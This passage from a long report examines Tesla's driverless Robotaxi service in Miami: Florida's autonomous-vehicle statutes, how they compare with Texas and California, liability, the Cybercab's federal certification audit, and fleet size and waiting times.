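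Tesla has not said how many remote staff support the Miami cars, or whether anyone watches them continuously. In its letter to Markey, Tesla mentioned only the Austin service, with Palo Alto as a backup, so it isn't certain that the same teams cover Florida. The company also has not published how often staff help a Miami car or take over the driving, or the delay on a connection that may run from Florida to Texas or California.

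No federal standard sets a maximum delay for remote staff. In March, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill with rules on delay, where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, and what companies must report about them.

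## Who is the driver under Florida law

In Florida, the legal operator of an unsupervised Robotaxi is the car's driving system. State law lets a fully autonomous vehicle use public roads without a licensed human in charge. Tesla could therefore launch in Miami without an employee in the car, and it probably did not need the state's permission.

The central provision is section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, published in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024). Its first two subsections remove the requirement for a licensed human operator and let the car run with or without a person in it. A law firm's copy, Syfert's *Florida Statute 316.85* (2025), opens with the same words. The Legislature last amended the section in 2019. No bill in the Florida Senate's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026) changes it,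 although that list covers only transportation bills.

### The software as operator

Florida wrote most of its traffic rules for human drivers. Section 316.003, the Florida Senate's *Definitions* (2025), defines an operator as a person in actual physical control of a motor vehicle. An empty car has no such person, so a rule requiring operators to stop at red lights would apply to no one. Section 316.85 solves this problem by treating the automated driving system as the operator whenever it is engaged, even if someone is sitting in the car. A Robotaxi passenger is therefore not the operator, and presumably does not break the drunk-driving law by riding while drunk.

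Florida law defines a "fully autonomous vehicle" as one with an automated driving system designed to work without a human operator. As with SAE's Level 4, the definition depends on what the maker designed the system to do, and the maker can limit where and when it drives. A Robotaxi that serves a few square miles and stops for lightning can therefore still qualify. The provisions on autonomous vehicles do not assign any official to check whether a vehicle meets the definition.

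An owner's Model Y doesn't qualify as fully autonomous, because Tesla designed its software for a person to supervise. The owner is still the operator and needs a license.

Florida also addressed remote staff by revising its definition of the driving task, in a transportation bill that became law on June 19, 2025 (FastDemocracy, *Transportation*, 2025). The task now excludes "event-based information, advice, instruction, or revised goals", according to the analysis in the Florida House of Representatives' *Transportation* (2025). An employee in Austin who advises a stuck car to go around a truck is therefore not driving it. The change makes it harder to argue that a car needing such advice can't do the whole driving task and so isn't autonomous.

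Florida also allows a remote employee to steer the car, which is part of the driving task. The Florida Senate definitions include a "teleoperation system", which lets a remote human supervise or perform some or all of the driving. An autonomous vehicle may run with nobody aboard while such a system is engaged. The remote human must be in the United States and have a US driver's license. Going by Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, its remote staff meet both conditions.

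If the cars have a true automated driving system, Florida lets them run without a human driver on board, whether or not someone supervises remotely. The dispute over whether Tesla's staff watch every ride therefore makes little difference to whether the rides are legal.

### Safe stops and insurance

Section 319.145, *Autonomous vehicles* (Florida Senate, 2024), sets the requirements for the car itself. An autonomous vehicle registered in Florida must be able to obey the state's traffic laws. It must also carry a label certifying that it meets federal safety standards if federal law requires one. The Model Y can meet this requirement because it is an ordinary production car.

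If a failure leaves the driving system unable to drive, a fully autonomous car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition". The section gives the example of stopping completely and switching on the hazard lamps. It doesn't specify where the car should stop, so a car that stopped in a busy lane with its hazard lamps on might comply, depending on what a court considered reasonably safe.

The safe-stop duty also applies only when the system fails, so it protects people much less from bad driving than from breakdowns. Software that misidentifies a red light as green has not failed in this sense, because it is still running and able to drive.

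Section 627.749, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* (2025), requires at least $1 million of primary liability coverage for death, injury and property damage. The policy must also include personal injury protection, which pays some medical bills regardless of fault, and the coverage that Florida requires against uninsured and underinsured drivers. The car's owner or the network can hold the policy, or they can split the coverage.

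These minimums apply while the car is driving itself and is either logged on to an "on-demand autonomous vehicle network" or engaged in a prearranged ride. That term covers any app that connects passengers with fully autonomous vehicles, so it includes Robotaxi. Such a network must also follow Florida's ride-hailing law, except for provisions that reasonably apply only to human drivers.

Section 322.015, the Florida Senate's *Exemption* (2025), excludes driverless cars from the whole chapter on driver's licenses. The software therefore needs no road test, and it has no license for the state to suspend after repeated violations, as a person would.

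### From test drivers to empty cars

Florida reached this position in stages. In 2012 it let manufacturers' employees and contractors test autonomous vehicles on public roads with a human operator present (Justia, *Operation of vehicles equipped with autonomous technology on roads for testing purposes*, 2012). By 2016 anyone with a valid license could operate one. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016) treated the person who switched on the system as the operator, even if that person was not in the car.

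The 2019 act made the automated driving system the operator. Lawmakers passed it on May 1 and the governor signed it on June 13, according to BillTrack50 (2019). Under the 2016 rules, Tesla would have needed a licensed person to engage each car's system and take legal responsibility as its operator, but the 2019 act removed that requirement. The law was seven years old when Tesla launched in Miami.

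The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to autonomous vehicle safety* (2026), or HB 1469, would have barred autonomous vehicles from carrying passengers or goods for hire without a licensed human in the car to monitor it and take control. It would have taken effect on July 1, 2026, two days before Tesla's launch, and made that launch illegal in the form it took. The bill died in its first subcommittee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1469* (2026).

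Other bills failed in the same session. The Florida Senate's *SB 1258* (2026) would have required a human aboard autonomous vehicles making deliveries to homes and businesses, and a state report on the effects on safety and jobs. A broader transportation package, the Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 1220* (2026), included criminal penalties for shooting at or damaging autonomous vehicles. It also died on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/CS/SB 1220* (2026).

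### Permits and public data

None of the five sections requires a permit for a driverless service, a register of driverless cars, or the publication of crashes and mileage. The cars need only ordinary registration. The ride-hailing law or an agency's rules could impose further duties, but section 316.85 says without conditions that a fully autonomous vehicle "may operate in this state". Tesla most likely needed qualifying cars and insurance, but no state approval of the service.

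A Miami resident who wants to know how many Robotaxis are on the road, or how far they have driven, has no obvious state record to consult. Florida police take reports of individual crashes, but in 2026 the Legislature voted to raise the damage threshold for mandatory crash reports from $500 to $2,000. If the governor approved the bill, the change takes effect on October 1, according to the Florida Senate summary. Some low-speed collisions would then go unrecorded by police, although Tesla must still report certain crashes to federal regulators.

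### What Miami-Dade still controls

The same section that allows empty cars also prevents cities and counties from regulating them. Local governments can't tax autonomous vehicles, charge them fees, apply taxi rules to them, or impose any "other requirement" on the vehicles, their driving systems or their operators. The Legislature's stated purpose was uniform law throughout Florida.

The phrase "other requirement" is very broad. Miami-Dade apparently can't make Tesla buy a taxi permit, limit the number of its cars, tax its rides or demand its trip data. Speed limits and road closures for all cars presumably still apply to a Robotaxi, since section 319.145 requires it to be able to follow traffic laws.

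The county has more power over sidewalk food delivery robots than over the Robotaxi. State law bars it from setting special rules for autonomous vehicles. But the law classes the robots as "personal delivery devices", which are generally not vehicles, so the ban does not cover them and the county can limit their speed. Miami Today's *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown* (2026) reported that the county's Transportation Committee advanced rules for the robots in October 2026.

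The main exception for cars is at airports and seaports, which may charge autonomous ride services reasonable fees, consistent with what they charge similar companies, and may designate staging and pickup areas. Miami-Dade could therefore decide where Tesla's cars may pick up passengers at Miami International Airport, but it could not charge robotaxis much more than other ride-hailing cars to keep them away.

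It is less clear whether the county could refuse Tesla altogether. Section 316.85 mentions fees and locations but no power to refuse, and a ban aimed at driverless cars looks like a forbidden "other requirement". But the section sets no deadline for choosing a pickup spot and doesn't require the airport to choose a convenient one, so the county could make pickups impractical without banning them. The Road to Autonomy found a Tesla staging lot on the edge of the airport two days after the launch, but that isn't evidence that the cars could pick up passengers at the terminals.

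### The same launch in Texas and California

In Texas, Tesla would have needed authorization from the Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying its first passenger. The conditions for authorization largely match those in Florida's section 319.145. The more important differences are that Texas keeps a register of authorized cars and that the department can withdraw authorization.

Tesla had already certified its software as Level 4 in Texas and was running driverless cars there, so a similar rule in Florida would probably have added paperwork without delaying the Miami launch.

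Tesla would have faced much stricter rules in California, where a company needs permission from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without a driver and separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers in them. If Florida had the same rules and Tesla held only the charter permit it uses in the Bay Area, it would have needed an employee at the wheel of every car in Miami on July 3.

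The states also differ in how police ticket a driverless car. In Texas, an officer must submit a sworn affidavit to the court, and the citation goes to the registered owner. Austin police had issued only six such citations to autonomous vehicles, according to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026). A court official told Axios that even identifying which company representative to summon was hard. Parking tickets are easier because they attach to the car, and the city had issued 21 to driverless companies' vehicles since November 2024, 20 of them to Waymo. The new Texas authorization rules don't address citations.

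Until this year, California police could ticket only a licensed human behind the wheel, as newmobility.news' *No driver, no excuse* (2026) explained. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes how officers in San Bruno could therefore do little when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Police can now issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer, according to Gadget Review's *California Cops Can Finally Ticket Driverless Cars*.

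Gadget Review dates the notices to July 1, while NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can’t Run from the Law* (2026) reported that the new rules took effect on May 1. July is more likely for the notices, because newmobility.news still reported a summer start a week after May 1.

| | Florida | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| State approval for driverless paid rides | Apparently none | Department of Motor Vehicles | DMV and Public Utilities Commission |
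| Approval that the state can withdraw | Apparently none | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives a moving citation for an empty car | Not specified in the autonomous-vehicle sections | Registered owner | Manufacturer |
| Likely effect on a July 3 launch | Tesla opened without an employee aboard | More paperwork | A human driver in every car |

### An empty car, a red light and a cyclist

Suppose an empty Robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger in Doral runs a red light, hits a cyclist and breaks the cyclist's leg.

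A human driver who hit a cyclist would have to stop, give their details and help. The 2019 act exempts fully autonomous cars from certain of these duties, including giving information and rendering aid, according to a Florida Senate summary. The exemption partly reflects the fact that an empty car can't give first aid, but the cyclist would have to depend on bystanders, or on a Tesla employee who saw the crash through the cameras and called an ambulance.

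The police would then have to decide whom to cite. The operator is the driving system, but Florida's definition of a "person" includes companies and not machines. Software can't pay a fine or appear in court, and section 316.85 doesn't identify who should do so in its place. Guessing Headlights' *Driverless Waymo Pulled Over in Miami*, citing the Arizona radio station KJZZ, reports that the company gets the ticket. That result is sensible, but it is inferred from the system's status as operator, and Tesla could contest it. If a red-light camera caught the car, the police could identify the registered owner from the license plate in the photograph.

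A Miami police officer pulled over a driverless Waymo on April 25, 2026, after following it for about five to seven blocks because it kept stopping in the middle of the road, according to Hoodline's *Miami Cop Pulls Over Empty Waymo Taxi While Rider Keeps Camera Rolling* (2026). Nobody received a citation, so the incident didn't settle who would get one.

Section 316.85 makes the system the operator only under the traffic chapter, and does not determine who owes the cyclist damages. The cyclist would have to sue under ordinary injury law, most obviously by arguing that Tesla's driving system was defective or that Tesla was negligent in putting it on the road. If a remote employee had wrongly told the car to proceed, the software would still be the operator under the 2025 definition, but Tesla could be liable for its employee's mistake.

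The cyclist might also sue Tesla as the car's owner, if it owns the Miami fleet. For about a century, Florida courts have held car owners responsible when people they allow to use their cars drive carelessly. A court would have to decide whether that rule applies when no person is driving. According to *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida* (Smatko, 2026), a memo from an injury law firm, no Florida court had issued a reported decision on injuries from a fully autonomous vehicle as of June 18, 2026.

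Judges would also have to choose a standard of care. They could compare the software with a careful human or with the best driving system available. The choice would hardly matter if the car ran a red light, since either would have stopped, but it could decide the case if a cyclist swerved into the car's path.

In this example Tesla would most likely have to pay. It built the car, wrote the software, runs the service and employs the remote staff, so it can't easily blame another company. Florida law protects a carmaker when someone else converts its vehicle into an autonomous one and the conversion causes the defect (Public.Law, *Exemption from liability for manufacturer when third party converts vehicle*). Tesla couldn't use this exemption because it made the car autonomous itself.

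The outcome might have been very different if the Legislature had passed Leek's *An act relating to liability of advanced driving system manufacturers and developers* (2026). This bill, SB 1616, would have shielded makers of driving systems from most injury claims unless the victim proved one of four things by clear and convincing evidence:

- a known manufacturing defect in the hardware
- a breach of a federal safety standard for such systems
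- driving outside the system's intended conditions
- fraud or deliberate concealment of a known, dangerous defect

A simple software error inside the service area fits none of these, so the cyclist would probably have lost a claim based on the system's design or performance. The bill died in the Senate's Judiciary Committee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026).

The $1 million insurance minimum would apply because the car was logged on to the network, even with no passenger. That is probably enough to cover a broken leg, but a severe brain injury could cost more, and Tesla would have to pay the rest if a court found it liable. If the car had logged off to charge, section 627.749 might not require the $1 million policy. The lack of required coverage would matter more with a small operator that couldn't pay a judgment than with Tesla.

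### The argument over a permissive law

Florida lets a company start running driverless cars before anyone outside the company has checked that its software makes fewer mistakes than people do. The best reason to allow them quickly is that human drivers kill so many people. If software drives better than people do, waiting for permits means more deaths. A Florida Senate analysis from 2019 cited federal figures of 37,133 road deaths in 2017, and of human error or other driver-related factors in 94 percent of serious crashes. The 94 percent figure covers only human drivers, so it can't show whether a particular company's software is safer.

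Uniform rules have a clearer practical benefit. Even Tesla's small first service area covered parts of several cities. Without the statewide bar on local rules, a 15-minute ride could have been subject to three sets of regulations, and one small city could have blocked the route.

A permit requirement would give Florida a permit to suspend after a serious crash. California's DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Florida officials would have no permit to suspend after a similar crash, so they might have to show that the cars no longer met section 319.145, or wait for federal regulators to act. It is fair to doubt how much else a permit would add, since Texas relies heavily on what companies state about their own cars, and Tesla obtained its authorization there.

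*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a bystander filmed a Waymo blocking an ambulance after a gunman killed three people outside an Austin bar. Texas now requires a plan for how emergency crews should handle driverless cars. California requires companies to respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds and to clear their cars within two minutes, according to Gadget Review. Florida's autonomous-vehicle sections contain neither requirement, and its cities aren't allowed to add one.

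HB 1469 was a poor solution to these problems. By requiring a human in every car, it would have ended driverless ride-hailing in Florida for all companies, whatever their safety records, and removed most of the reason to build a robotaxi. The lack of public data is a stronger objection to the current law, and it is easier to fix. Florida could require companies to publish their crashes and mileage without making them wait for a permit. Without the mileage, nobody outside Tesla can calculate its crash rate in Miami.

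## The Cybercab in Miami

Tesla launched its Miami service with Model Ys, which it also sells to families. The car it designed for the service is the Cybercab, a gold two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs have been in the Miami area since the spring of 2026, but as of December 2 customers could ride in them only in Austin and Dallas, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla has scheduled the first Miami rides for December 10.

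Some of the reporting has been confused because a Cybercab can be in a city without being available to anyone there. A car on display may not drive at all, and one being tested on public roads may have a Tesla employee aboard. Customers can ride in it only once it is in paid service. Whether the car is on sale is a separate matter, because Tesla can run taxis without selling them.

The Cybercab entered paid service in Austin in September. It was not yet on sale that month, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. In late October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported that Tesla aimed to deliver the first cars to customers by the end of the year. Tesla's target price is under $30,000, according to *Tesla's Miami Robotaxi Hub* (2026), a post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. Most buyers may be businesses, since Tesla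 has asked people whether they want to buy and run fleets of Cybercabs, and the car can't use an ordinary home charger.

### A car without manual controls

Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024 and began regular production near Austin in April 2026. The car weighs 3,113 pounds and can go about 290 miles on a charge. Its doors open automatically, and it has no side mirrors or rear window. Tesla says it chose two seats because more than 90 percent of the miles people travel by car are in cars carrying one or two people. It sends a Model Y for larger groups.

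The important difference between the Cybercab and Tesla's Model Y robotaxis is that nobody can drive the Cybercab by hand. Both rely on cameras alone, whereas Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

The Texas Tribune (2026) pointed out that Cybercab passengers have no way to take control in an emergency. Tesla already forbids riders to sit in the driver's seat of a Model Y, so this matters more to Tesla than to riders. If the software starts to make mistakes, Tesla can't put a safety driver in a Cybercab and could only add a monitor.

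A Cybercab that breaks down is also harder to move than a stalled Model Y, which a firefighter can in principle get into and steer out of the way. The Austin Fire Department said that the Cybercab's lack of controls could make it harder to clear one that was blocking a street. Its crews have trained to move the car using the touchscreen, though this presumably requires the car's electronics to be working.

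Emergency crews in Miami-Dade will need the same training. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* describes the car as Level 4 and gives crews a phone number.

### On display, on the street and in a parking lot

From April 29 to May 3, 2026, Tesla ran an "Autonomy Pop-Up" at Lummus Park in Miami Beach, during the Formula 1 Miami Grand Prix fan festival. It invited visitors to see the Cybercab, meet its humanoid robot Optimus and buy merchandise. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab just rolled through Miami inside a glass box* (2026) describes a Tesla Cybertruck pickup towing the Cybercab through the crowd in a glass case marked "Future is Autonomous".

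The car was therefore on display and did not drive itself anywhere. The event is good evidence that Tesla was promoting its service in the area two months before the launch, but no evidence that the Cybercab could handle Miami's streets. Miami Beach, where visitors saw the car, was still outside Tesla's service area in November.

On July 4, the day after the Robotaxi launch, someone spotted a Cybercab on the streets of Miami. The fleet that carried customers consisted of Model Ys, so Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Launches in Miami* (2026) goes too far when it calls this the first confirmed sighting of a Cybercab in "the Miami fleet".

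It is unclear whether the car had temporary controls or anyone aboard, but Tesla's tests elsewhere offer some clues. On June 29, Tesla announced "engineering tests" of the first production Cybercab in Austin. Electrek noted that Tesla's video showed a person in the passenger seat, whom the company described as a safety monitor. Tesla's earlier prototypes had a steering wheel and pedals, according to The Next Web's *Tesla starts testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (2026).

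The Miami car could therefore have been a prototype with a driver or a production car with a monitor. It is less likely to have been empty, because that would have gone beyond what Tesla had just shown in Austin, where it had far more experience, and the company would probably have advertised it. The sighting was probably a test.

By July 12, Tesla had parked about 21 Cybercabs with Florida license plates in a lot near Miami International Airport. Basenor reported that none had entered service. Florida apparently requires no approval for the Cybercab or the Model Y, and federal regulators don't approve a car's design before the company puts it on the road. Basenor's claim that Tesla already had approval for the Model Y and needed further sign-off for a car without controls is therefore misleading.

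The number of cars on the lot grew over the summer. Sawyer Merritt, who posts Tesla news on X, counted 35 Cybercabs there on September 5, according to *Amazon cargo plane crash stops right before Tesla Cybercab fleet* (Alvarez, 2026). The next day, an Amazon cargo jet overran a runway and stopped just short of the lot, in a crash that killed five people. It is unclear whether the crash damaged any Cybercabs. Alvarez confirmed that the cars on the lot had not yet carried customers in Miami.

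Tesla probably tested some of these cars on local roads during the fall. It had tested production Cybercabs in Austin for about two months before letting customers ride in them. It is unclear how much testing Tesla did in Miami or whether monitors were aboard.

### Rides in Austin and Dallas

Paid Cybercab rides began in Austin on the night of September 3, after an invitation-only event. Tesla had authorization to operate 45 of the cars commercially, according to *Tesla Cybercab Is Now Taking Paying Customers In Austin* (Smith, 2026). Customers could not specifically request a Cybercab. The app assigned cars based on group size and availability.

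In September, Tesla's app offered rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but Smith reported that the Cybercab appeared only in Austin, and Alvarez reported the same on September 7. The claim that Cybercab rides were available in all six cities is therefore wrong. Tesla uses one app for both models, so people could have taken an announcement that the Cybercab had joined Robotaxi to mean that it had joined in every city.

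Guests at the launch event said the car drove more smoothly than private cars running FSD software. Tesla chose the guests, so their praise is weak evidence of how well the car drives and of how the general public will take to it. The headline of *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* (Condon, 2026) cites a finding that 70 percent of Americans are uncomfortable with driverless cars. A nervous customer in Austin presumably couldn't choose a Model Y instead of a Cybercab unless they were traveling in a group of three.

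Ordinary rides soon showed one practical limit, the lack of highway driving that caused the 70-minute trip in Austin.

On September 23, someone petitioned federal regulators to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and included links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency's file lists no crashes or injuries, and the allegation remains unproven.

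Dallas became the second Cybercab city on November 19, eleven weeks after Austin. The six other cities where Tesla ran driverless cars still had only Model Ys. The Dallas launch shows that Tesla was willing and able to expand while federal regulators were questioning whether the car was legal, but it gives little new information about how well the car drives.

### What federal law requires

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards mostly govern how cars are built, not who drives them. Tesla can leave a Model Y's driver's seat empty without changing the car's brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors, so running Model Ys without drivers in Miami raised no new question under these standards.

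The Cybercab raises a compliance question because it lacks equipment that several federal safety standards call for. Standard 135, for example, states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). A company that wants to put a car without a brake pedal on the road can certify that the car already complies, apply for an exemption, or wait for the government to change the rule.

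Tesla chose to certify that the Cybercab meets federal standards. In the United States, the maker certifies its own cars and must attach a label to each one. The government doesn't test and approve new models in advance, but NHTSA investigates if a car later appears not to meet the standards. Basenor's *Cybercab Spotted With Federal Compliance Sticker* reports that the Cybercab has a label stating that it "conforms to all applicable U.S. federal safety, bumper, and theft prevention standards".

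Most of the dispute is about the word "applicable". Tesla would probably argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that never has a driver. This argument has some merit, since the foot control exists so that a driver can stop the car, and a pedal within a passenger's reach might make a driverless car more dangerous.

The argument is weaker, though, as a reading of the current rules. The sentence about foot controls has no exception for driverless cars. On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed to amend Standard 135 so that vehicles designed never to have a human driver would not need manual brake controls, which suggests the agency thinks the current rule requires them. Tesla could answer that agencies sometimes amend a rule just to remove doubt about its meaning.

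The second option is an exemption, which lets a company put a limited number of noncompliant vehicles on the road. Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks manual controls, first tried self-certification in 2022. NHTSA questioned the certification, and the two sides were deadlocked for about two years until Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026). The exemption allowed Zoox to start charging passengers but did not change the standards for other companies.

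An exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 cars a year. Axios attributes Tesla's choice to this cap, since Musk's plans depend on making millions of Cybercabs. But the cap can't have been an immediate obstacle, because NHTSA estimated in September that its investigation covered about 1,000 Cybercabs. Tesla may have wanted to avoid the wait, or to avoid conceding that its car doesn't comply, which would make it harder to later build more than 2,500 a year.

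The third option, a change to the rules, was unfinished when Tesla began paid rides. NHTSA said on September 4 that it was working on eight sets of changes, including changes to the standards for brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. It hoped to finish them in the coming months and said the existing standards would remain in force until then.

| Option | Who decides | Limit on numbers | Who has tried it |
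|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The maker, subject to later investigation | None | Zoox in 2022, Tesla in 2026 |
| Exemption | NHTSA, in advance | 2,500 vehicles a year | Zoox, approved in July 2026 |
| Changing the standards | NHTSA, for all makers | None | Unfinished in September 2026 |

### The NHTSA audit

On September 3, the day that paid rides began in Austin, NHTSA opened an "audit query" to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification of the Cybercab (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Among other things, the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply to the vehicle.

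A week later, on September 10, the agency issued a special order with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) explains that a special order is a legal demand, unlike an audit query, which is only a request. Tesla could face penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. These penalties do not cover building a noncompliant car.

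In one request, the agency asked Tesla which standards it considers inapplicable. Other requests concern particular parts, such as mirrors and turn signals that switch off when the driver turns the steering wheel back. According to Rivers, the agency also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car.

The question about temporary controls raises the possibility that Tesla certified the car another way, by attaching a brake pedal and steering wheel for the required tests and removing them before carrying passengers. But as Rivers noted, other rules bar a carmaker from disabling required safety equipment.

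Two documents hint that removable controls exist. NHTSA's file describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, and Tesla's emergency guide says it is "not typically equipped" with a steering wheel or pedals. Both phrases suggest that some Cybercabs have had manual controls, but those could be the earlier prototypes. The phrases also don't show how Tesla certified the production cars.

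Tesla originally had until September 30 to reply. It asked for eight more weeks, and the agency gave it until October 30. Tesla replied, but the public version is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential business information, so nobody outside Tesla and the government can judge the answers. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect engineering data, and the confidentiality isn't evidence that the answers are bad. But Tesla could surely have revealed which standards it considers inapplicable without giving away much about its engineering.

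NHTSA had not announced a finding when Rivers wrote about the reply on November 6, and the audit appears to remain open. The audit has not stopped Tesla from running the cars. Tesla told the agency at the start that it planned to add vehicles and locations gradually, and it has since done so in Dallas.

If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab doesn't comply, Tesla would normally have to recall the cars and fix them. Tesla can handle many recalls with software updates, but an update can't add a brake pedal. The decision could also cause problems under Florida's rule on certification labels. Tesla could then apply for an exemption, as Zoox did, or argue its case in court.

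The inquiry seems more likely to end quietly. The Zoox dispute lasted about two years, and NHTSA hopes to rewrite the relevant standards in much less time. Once it does, a car without a pedal could be legal to build, and whether Tesla's first cars complied would matter less. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, told investors that the company had "a great relationship" with the head of NHTSA, according to Axios. But NHTSA demanded sworn answers within a week, which suggests that it doesn't intend to overlook the problem.

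Tesla is also in a better position than Zoox was, because it is collecting fares during the investigation, whereas Zoox couldn't charge passengers until it had its exemption. Delay therefore does Tesla little harm, although every car it adds before a decision is another it might have to recall.

### The December 10 date

Tesla's Robotaxi account announced the Miami date by posting an image of a gold Cybercab among the shadows of palm trees, with the words "Cybercab Miami" and the caption "12/10", according to Schock (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab*. Schock found no fuller announcement and treated the date as a hint, but Kothari wrote that Tesla had said service would begin that day.

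Kothari is probably right about what Tesla meant. The company had announced its whole Miami service in two lines in July, so a picture and a date are about as much detail as it usually gives. It had also kept Cybercabs near the airport for months. But the picture doesn't show how many cars will run, whether they will cover the whole Miami service area, or whether they will take expressways.

As of December 5, Cybercab rides in Miami are scheduled but have not begun. If they start on time, Miami will be the third city with the car and the first outside Texas. Customers may not notice much change at first, because they will use the same app and may still get a Model Y.

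## Cars, waiting times and fares

If Tesla has no car to send when a customer in Miami enters a destination, the Robotaxi app shows a message about high demand instead of a fare and a waiting time. The customer can't get a ride at that moment, regardless of what the map shows.

News stories about the size of Tesla's service use several numbers. Authorized vehicles are the cars listed in a state's register as allowed to run driverless. Only some of them are on the road on a given day, and fewer still are free at a given moment, because the others are charging, carrying someone or driving to a pickup. The number of free cars matters most to someone waiting for a ride, but only Tesla knows it. Completed rides measure how much people used the service.

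There is no official count for Miami, and Tesla doesn't publish the number of cars or rides by city. On December 2 the company announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not tell whether that included supervised driving. The best evidence about Miami comes from people who went to see how many cars were running in the first days.

### Two or three cars in July

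The Road to Autonomy's estimate of two cars on launch day is a minimum, because its riders saw only the license plates of cars assigned to them, and a third car could have served other customers all day. But riders rarely get the same car twice in a large fleet, so the repeated plates suggest a small one. On July 11, The Road to Autonomy listed a podcast episode whose title gave the number of Robotaxis in Miami as three.

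CleanTechnica reported on July 9 that people who track license plates had spotted only a few cars. Robotaxi Tracker did not yet list Miami.

Tesla had more cars than that in the city. Two days after the launch, The Road to Autonomy saw roughly a dozen Model Ys at the lot near the airport, along with the Cybercabs. It is unclear why Tesla wasn't using them all. It may have been adding cars slowly as a precaution, or still testing some of them. The best estimate for early July is two or three cars carrying customers and about a dozen on hand.

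Tesla probably still had few cars in service in Miami later that month. On July 21, when Tesla launched Robotaxi in Orlando and Tampa, Electrek put Tesla's entire unsupervised fleet at about 21 cars, most of them presumably in Texas.

### The first riders

The Road to Autonomy's riders had trouble getting their first car. The app repeatedly showed "high service demand", and Tesla canceled several of their bookings. EVANNEX, retelling the same visit, adds that one Model Y arrived and then left without them, apparently before the seven-minute waiting period was over.

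These riders had traveled to Miami for the launch, and they kept waiting when someone who only wanted to get home would have called an Uber. Their newsletter is careless with numbers. It reports that the error at the start of rides occurred "in 98%" of them, which is impossible with a dozen rides or fewer, since one exception would lower the share to about 92 percent or less. Their account of the waits is still credible, because they were enthusiastic about the service and had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

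Launch day was also a bad day to measure ordinary demand, since some people were probably requesting rides just to try the car. EVANNEX mentions another early rider, Justin Merman, who often uses ride-hailing in Miami and posted several short videos. Such clips show that rides took place, but they are a poor guide to availability because people rarely film failed attempts to get a car.

A very small fleet turns people away even when demand is low. Suppose each ride occupies a car for 20 minutes, including the drive to the customer. Two cars can give at most six rides an hour. If three people an hour request a ride at random times, and leave if no car is free, one in five will be turned away, by Erlang's loss formula. With ten cars and five times as many requests, only about one in 50 would be turned away. Tesla could therefore have improved its service in Miami a great deal by adding a few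 cars.

### What reporters measured in Texas

Nobody appears to have published systematic measurements of waiting times in Miami. The best comparison is Austin, where a reporter checked the app eight times a day for three weeks in April 2026, according to Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026). The wait was longer than 15 minutes in about half of the checks and at least 25 minutes in more than a quarter. No car was available in 27 percent of the checks.

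City officials said Tesla had about 50 cars in Austin around then, some with safety monitors. The waiting times came from that fleet, before Tesla expanded the service area in June. Electrek later reported the same times alongside a count of about 20 cars for the whole metropolitan area, which wrongly suggests that they came from the smaller fleet. If Austin really had only 20 cars after the expansion, customers probably waited even longer.

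The figure of 20 may be a mistake. In late May, Robotaxi Tracker counted 20 unsupervised cars in use over seven days across all of Tesla's cities, according to the car-news site Carscoops. Fourteen were in Austin, three in Dallas and three in Houston. Electrek may have reported the total for all the cities as Austin's, or included some cars with monitors.

Ethan McKanna, Robotaxi Tracker's creator, used a more thorough method in Austin soon after the 2025 launch. His server requested a waiting time from Tesla's system every five minutes for about ten places, according to Futurism's *Small Time*. He counted a place as served if the system returned a waiting time, and as unserved if it returned "high service demand" or any other error. This method covers nights and quiet areas that a reporter would miss, but it slightly overstates the shortage of cars because some errors have other causes.

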